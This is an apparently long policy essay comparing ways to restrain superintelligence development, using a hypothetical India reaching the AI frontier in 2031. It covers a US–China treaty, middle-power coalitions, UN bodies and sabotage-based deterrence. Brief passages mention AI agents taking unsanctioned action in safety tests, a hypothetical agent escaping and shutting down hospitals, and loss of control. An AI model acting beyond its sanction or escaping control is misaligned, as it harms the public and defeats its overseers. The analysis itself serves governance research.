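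To test all four, suppose the United States and China stop at the level of the best models of 2028, and India becomes able to pass that level in 2031. On the cost trend assumed earlier, matching a 2028 model would by then cost only about $240 million. India could stop at the same level, demand something in return for stopping, or carry on and take the lead alone.

### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

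Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Its fifteen articles would halt progress towards ASI, possibly for decades. The agreement would cap new training runs at 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models at 10²³. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a few hidden chips would be of little use.

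An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical body below it. The head of that body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

This rule makes inaction risky. A fixed limit on computation weakens as algorithms improve, and the treaty proposal acknowledges that some progress may continue despite its limits on research. A deadlocked council would in effect loosen the limit. Negotiators could reverse this by making the limit fall automatically unless both countries agreed to stop the reduction.

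Enforcement would be unequal. Inspecting a suspicious site would need the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, while India could not. The two countries would rely on their own intelligence agencies to watch each other. Any member could also take "protective actions" against a state that seemed to be building ASI, whether or not that state had signed. Members could launch cyberattacks, seize chips and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

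Outsiders would have a strong incentive to join, since members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while sellers would normally have to refuse non-members. Leaving would be hard because a departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and others could still attack it if it then pursued ASI. These terms are meant to stop a country from leaving with its chips and starting to train the next day. But a government that decided to leave might also refuse to hand anything over, and the authors acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the NPT.

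India would see the terms as unequal. The ban on new training would apply to everyone, but countries could keep running their existing models, and developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. American and Chinese companies could therefore go on using systems that India was forbidden to match. Both American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve each Indian training run above 10²² operations in writing, so China could veto Indian research. India would have much the same reasons to refuse these terms as it had to refuse the NPT.

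If India stayed out, it would face a chip embargo from 2028. The embargo might keep it from reaching the frontier until well after 2031, just as export controls slowed its nuclear programme. But if India reached the frontier anyway, a threat to bomb its data centres would not be very believable, because India has nuclear weapons.

The treaty allows the council to add members, and its drafters expect states with significant power to join. A seat would give India a veto and end most of the inequality, but would also make decisions harder. If each member had an independent 10 per cent chance of blocking a proposal, a council of two would pass 81 per cent of proposals, a council of three 73 per cent and a council of five 59 per cent.

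The authors do not expect governments to sign all this at once and sketch one possible route in six stages. The two leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. Limits would come only in the next stages. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles one part of this early work, but it does not include the reports or the advance notice.

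### Could other states force the pace?

A coalition of middle powers could commit to restraint first and then use its markets, its supplies or a joint AI project to press the two leading powers. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that this kind of pressure never worked very well and is now hopeless. He notes that the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, and that a developer that found a European rule too burdensome could ask the American government to retaliate. He sees no way Washington would let other countries dictate its AI policy.

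The laws that middle powers have passed mostly support him. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were legally binding. Prohibitions targeted what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system is able to do. They also describe an argument that companies can sell the same model everywhere and just give European customers more paperwork. A country that refuses to buy a model cannot stop its developer from training it and using it at home, which further weakens market pressure as a way to enforce a ceiling on capability.

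Schwab and colleagues are less pessimistic than Leicht. They agree that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that bind the leading laboratories, but conclude that these states could start building the testing bodies and reporting systems a treaty would need without waiting for Washington or Beijing.

Supplies offer much more leverage than markets. *The Future's Not Set* describes Judith Dada's proposal in the *Economist* for a coalition that would combine Dutch lithography, South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. Each asset is fragile alone, but together they might give the members a strong negotiating position. The essay warns that the United States could pick off its allies one by one.

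A single irreplaceable supplier could cut off advanced chips, which reduces that danger. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each had an independent 50 per cent chance of resisting American pressure, the chance that at least one would resist would be 88 per cent. But a country that resisted alone would suffer all the retaliation, so each would rather leave it to another. The United States takes most of the world's new AI chips and protects several of the suppliers, so it would have the motive and the means to punish countries that resisted.

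Leicht accepts that the suppliers have real leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal". He discusses a plan by the company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI in which, by his account, middle powers would threaten to sabotage the critical digital infrastructure of a former ally. He credits the two groups with being honest about what forcing a halt would take, but objects that the plan has no way out once begun and richly rewards any member that deserts.

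The members might also want opposite things. Dada's coalition would use its leverage to get access to American frontier models, and most other plans for middle powers also aim to obtain AI rather than limit it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, for example, proposes that they pool their capabilities in areas such as transport and health care, and support them through binding, reciprocal government purchasing. A government would find it hard to use the same threat to demand both access to American AI and limits on it.

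### A third builder as a bargaining chip

Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle powers build frontier models together. They argue that a country without its own models must either depend on a foreign supplier, which can cut off service or set the terms, or use less AI and fall behind. Members of the partnership would contribute money, chips, data or staff in return for guaranteed access to the results, roughly as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN. K. VijayRaghavan, formerly the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, is a co-author, and India would be a plausible member.

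The plan is for responsible development, not restraint, and if it succeeded, Washington and Beijing would have a third builder to deal with. But the option to build could be useful in a negotiation. A coalition that could reach the frontier might agree to stay below a ceiling in exchange for access to the leaders' models, which would save it most of the cost of building its own.

That cost could be enormous, since the coalition would have to pay for its first cluster, repeated training runs and new generations of hardware. Tom Reed, summarising a podcast with Leicht, reports Leicht's estimate that a frontier model built by American allies would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. Leicht considers the project a last resort and doubts it will happen. He would rather see middle powers offer data centres and industrial goods in return for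 access to American models. If the United States shares his doubts, the coalition will gain little by threatening to build its own model.

In the example, a coalition that included India could negotiate with the two leaders as a bloc in 2031. The leaders would face one new partner instead of several, and the coalition's members could watch one another inside a shared project. But India would have to let other members help decide how it used its most advanced AI, and it has usually preferred to keep such decisions for itself.

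Some proposals would protect middle powers without limiting what anyone builds. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that these countries can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. Leicht also wants them to invest in defences against misuse. Such resilience weakens the case for racing, so his advice might help restraint even though he offers it as an alternative to it.

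Forethought, a research organisation, published a plan with a more unusual second stage. Middle powers would first keep as much economic and military leverage as they could, then use it to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China crush them. Because this would be a rule of conduct built into the AI, a leader might accept it more easily than a ceiling. But other countries would need to know that the owner had not secretly trained the refusal out, which is far harder to check than the number of chips.

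### A seat for every country

In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed an international agency for superintelligence modelled on the IAEA, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the idea. Less than a year later, the search for a single institution had faded, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024). Klein and Patrick instead expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with none in charge of the rest. Different bodies would assess the science, set standards, share the benefits and deal with security threats.

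A patchwork can start without a treaty, and each task can have the members it needs. Klein and Patrick also warn that it may leave gaps and let unhappy states shop around for a body they prefer or create a rival. That would do little harm to a programme for training engineers in poorer countries, which several bodies could run at once, but it would ruin a ceiling on capability, because governments would choose whichever body set the loosest limit.

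The UN's advantage is that everyone belongs to it. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* made this point as the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva, arguing that no club of powerful states or companies can claim the same. The corresponding weakness, according to Chatham House, is that consensus decisions tend to sink to the lowest common denominator. The UN also generally cannot override a powerful state on technology.

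In the example, a universal agreement would be most useful before India reached the frontier. In 2028, India would give up little by promising to stay below a ceiling it could not yet pass, just as most members of the NPT joined without a bomb to give up. Such a promise is easier to break than to refuse to make, and the UN could not hold India to it in 2031. But India would then have to openly break a commitment that other countries had kept, instead of merely declining to join a club that others had founded without it.

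### Threats without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can already restrain one another without a formal agreement. A state that feared a rival was about to gain lasting dominance through AI, or lose control of it, could sabotage the project. It might begin with covert cyberattacks and escalate to bombing data centres. If every state expects sabotage, none should try to gain such dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They want states to make their threats clearer and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

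Under this system, a state would not have to believe any promises, but it would have to detect a dangerous project in time. Nuclear deterrence is simpler because a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack. Here, the state must attack first, based on a guess about what a training run will produce. If it acts early, it may destroy an ordinary commercial project, and if it waits, the developer may already have copied the finished model elsewhere. Bombing would destroy chips but not knowledge, so it might delay the project by only months, at the risk of a wider war. If AI sped up AI research, the state could have only weeks to decide.

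The threat also works best against a state that pulls ahead. Two states advancing at the same pace might tolerate each other's projects, although the risk of losing control would grow for both.

More states can make this threat than can build frontier AI. Russia has few advanced chips, but it has skilled hackers and long-range missiles. Deterrence could therefore involve several powers while only two led in AI, and mistaken attacks would become more likely. Suppose each state has a 2 per cent chance a year of wrongly attacking any given rival's project. The chance of at least one mistaken attack is 4 per cent a year with two states but about 22 per cent with four, because the number of pairs of attacker and target rises from two to twelve.

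Genuine threats could become less reliable at the same time. Suppose that stopping a project is worth *b* to each rival, and that whichever rival attacks it pays a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. A single rival would always attack. Several would each hope that another did it. If *n* rivals cannot agree on who should act, and each attacks just often enough that the others gain nothing by changing their own plans, the chance that nobody attacks is

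(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

If the cost is half the benefit, the project escapes 25 per cent of the time with two rivals and 35 per cent with three. With more rivals, a victim would also have more suspects after a covert attack, so a state could more easily sabotage a harmless competitor without being blamed.

In 2031, India would face threats from both Washington and Beijing, each of which would prefer the other to take the risk of attacking a nuclear power. India could also make threats. So deterrence would adjust to a new power without negotiation, but it would give India no reason to stop except fear.

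The four forms compare as follows.

| | Two-power treaty | Middle-power coalition | UN and patchwork | Mutual threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to join | United States and China | States outside the two leaders | Any state that attends | Nobody joins |
| Offer to outsiders | Supervised chips | Shared models | A voice, help with skills | None |
| Threat to outsiders | Embargo, possible attack | Loss of supplies or markets | Little | Sabotage |
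| Who decides | Both leaders, by consensus | Members, by rules not yet settled | Each body separately | Each state alone |
| Who enforces | Members, chiefly the two leaders | Suppliers and regulators | Mostly governments at home | Whichever state attacks |
| India in 2031 | Wants a council seat | Bargains as part of a bloc | Has promised, but can leave | Makes threats as well as facing them |

Governments could combine the three approaches. A treaty between two powers could set the limit, suppliers could withhold chips from states that rejected it, and a UN body could share out the benefits. The treaty would still have to address India's position.

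### The price of India's restraint

The race model of Roussel and colleagues, extended to three equally capable states, gives a rough idea of what India might want. This version keeps the earlier settings and sets *C* to 1, which puts defeat halfway in value between a safe victory and losing control. If all three states pause, each has a one-in-three chance of a safe victory. If India races alone, its chance of winning rises to 51 per cent, but 15 per cent of those victories end in catastrophe. Racing alone therefore leaves India 0.027 better off than if all three paused, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

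If India's government valued a safe victory at $10 trillion, racing alone would be worth about $270 billion to it. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a permanent payment of $13 billion to $14 billion a year would be worth the same. If India raced, the United States and China would together lose more than twelve times what India gained, so all three could be better off if those two paid it to pause. The price depends heavily on how much India fears losing control. If *C* were 0.5, the price would rise to about $650 billion, and if *C* were above 1.35, India would want to pause without payment.

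These sums are only as reliable as the model, but the form of the payment matters under any assumptions. India could take a lump sum and then resume work, whereas yearly benefits would stop if it broke the agreement. Paying India because it had reached the frontier would also encourage Brazil or Saudi Arabia to start a programme to be paid for ending it. The founders could avoid this by giving the same benefits to every member that complied, whether or not it could build frontier models.

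Access to AI would probably be worth more to India than cash, and would cost the founders less. They could offer Indian companies the leading permitted models on the same commercial terms as American ones. India would want protection against a later president cutting it off. Computing power in India would be the surest guarantee, since nobody could withdraw it by cancelling an account, but it would also help India restart quickly if it left. For a similar problem between the leaders, the draft treaty suggests that states could place important data centres in third countries, or install switches that let each side permanently disable the other's chips. India might accept such a switch if it held one too.

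India could also get guaranteed access from one superpower without any restraint agreement. Chatham House describes an option in which a middle power commits fully to one leader's technology in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The founders would have to offer better terms. India wants to avoid depending on either East or West, which would help the founders because a treaty could guarantee access to both.

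Equal treatment might be the hardest of India's demands to meet. The founders could retire every model above the ceiling, but they would lose valuable products. They could instead let other members use those models under supervision. The founders would still control the best systems, but the other members would lose much of their practical disadvantage. Giving India a seat on the council would cost no money, but it would reduce the founders' control, and China might object to giving a rival a veto.

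### Safety in numbers

Some people would welcome India's arrival at the frontier. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that people pay too little attention to the dangers of a single controller. One government or company in sole charge of superintelligence could permanently impose its values on everyone. Ruthless people would compete hardest to control the system. A single accident or break-in could affect everything, and fewer independent experts would test the system for signs that it was deceiving its owners. Rivals who expected one party to gain sole control might also attack before that happened.

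The argument counts against a race that one state wins, so it can support a ceiling, which keeps any state from getting far ahead. It also counts against a treaty that lets two governments control everybody's chips. The treaty's proponents accept that governments could abuse the monitoring, but think a race is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of ASI.

More builders would reduce the danger of domination but increase the danger of an accident. Suppose the chance that someone uses AI to dominate the world is 30 per cent with one builder, 10 per cent with two and 5 per cent with three. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern that supporters of multipolarity expect. Suppose also that each builder independently risks a catastrophic loss of control.

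| Builders | Chance of avoiding both, if each has a 15% accident risk | Chance of avoiding both, if each has a 2% accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 2 | 65% | 86% |
| 3 | 58% | 89% |

A third builder helps if the technology is safe and does harm if it is dangerous. Disagreements about multipolarity may therefore come from different views on how likely developers are to lose control.

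They may also be conflating the number of independent centres of power with the number of ASI builders. A world needs several such centres to stop one from dominating, but they do not each have to build ASI. They could sit on the council that sets the limits, own some of the monitored chips and employ their own inspectors. India's seat would add a check on Washington and Beijing without adding another source of accident risk.

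### Waiting for a crisis

None of these agreements currently has much political support. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis. They write that the United States prefers to shield its industry from regulation, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its models. A disaster could speed up decisions, weaken vetoes and make inaction look worse than an agreement.

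They cite several past crises as precedents. The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident led to international rules on nuclear safety. The 2007–08 financial crisis led to stricter requirements for banks and a new Financial Stability Board. The 2017 WannaCry attack, in which hackers locked computers and demanded payment, led countries to strengthen their cyber agencies. The response to COVID-19 was disjointed, and they present it as a warning that crises do not reliably produce good rules.

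These cases are stronger evidence for a duty to notify than for a ceiling, because rules on reactor safety and bank capital did not require a leading power to give up a strategic advantage. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a closer parallel, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests the following year, though both kept building weapons. A crisis is not always necessary, since Brazil and Argentina opened their nuclear plants to each other without one.

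The summer of 2026 was a small test. Schwab and colleagues note that, besides the attack on Hugging Face in July, the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action. Two months later the United States and China agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, but not on any limit on capability. These incidents may have been too minor to count as the crisis Wilkinson and her colleagues have in mind.

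Even a crisis that gave only moderate evidence of danger could change a government's decision. Suppose a leader would support a halt if the chance that ASI would end in catastrophe were above 10 per cent, and currently puts that chance at 4 per cent. By Bayes' rule, an accident would be enough to change the leader's position if it were about 2.7 times as likely in a world where ASI would end in catastrophe as in one where it would not. For a leader who started at 1 per cent, the accident would have to be 11 times as likely.

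The lessons governments drew from a crisis would depend on whom they blamed. If an American AI agent escaped and shut down Chinese hospitals, Beijing might conclude that nobody can control such systems, that America had attacked, or that China needed stronger AI to defend itself. A crisis is also useful only if people survive it with enough power left to respond, and they might not if they lost control of an ASI.

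Even if the right kind of crisis comes, waiting for it makes an agreement harder to enforce. At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, an agreement delayed by three years would have to control clusters 27 times smaller to enforce the same ceiling. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments prepare now, with draft treaties that contain agreed red lines, safety institutes with formal powers in an emergency, ways to shut models down, and private channels between rivals. Chatham House adds that the drafts should come in separate parts, so that governments can choose those that fit the crisis, and should use existing means of enforcement where possible. After Chernobyl, negotiators could meet at the IAEA, which had existed for almost thirty years.

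Preparation matters most to countries outside the two leading powers. In an emergency, Washington and Beijing might agree on a text within weeks and present it to everyone else. If India wanted a council seat or guaranteed access to models, it would do better to get those terms into the drafts beforehand than to ask for them in 2031.
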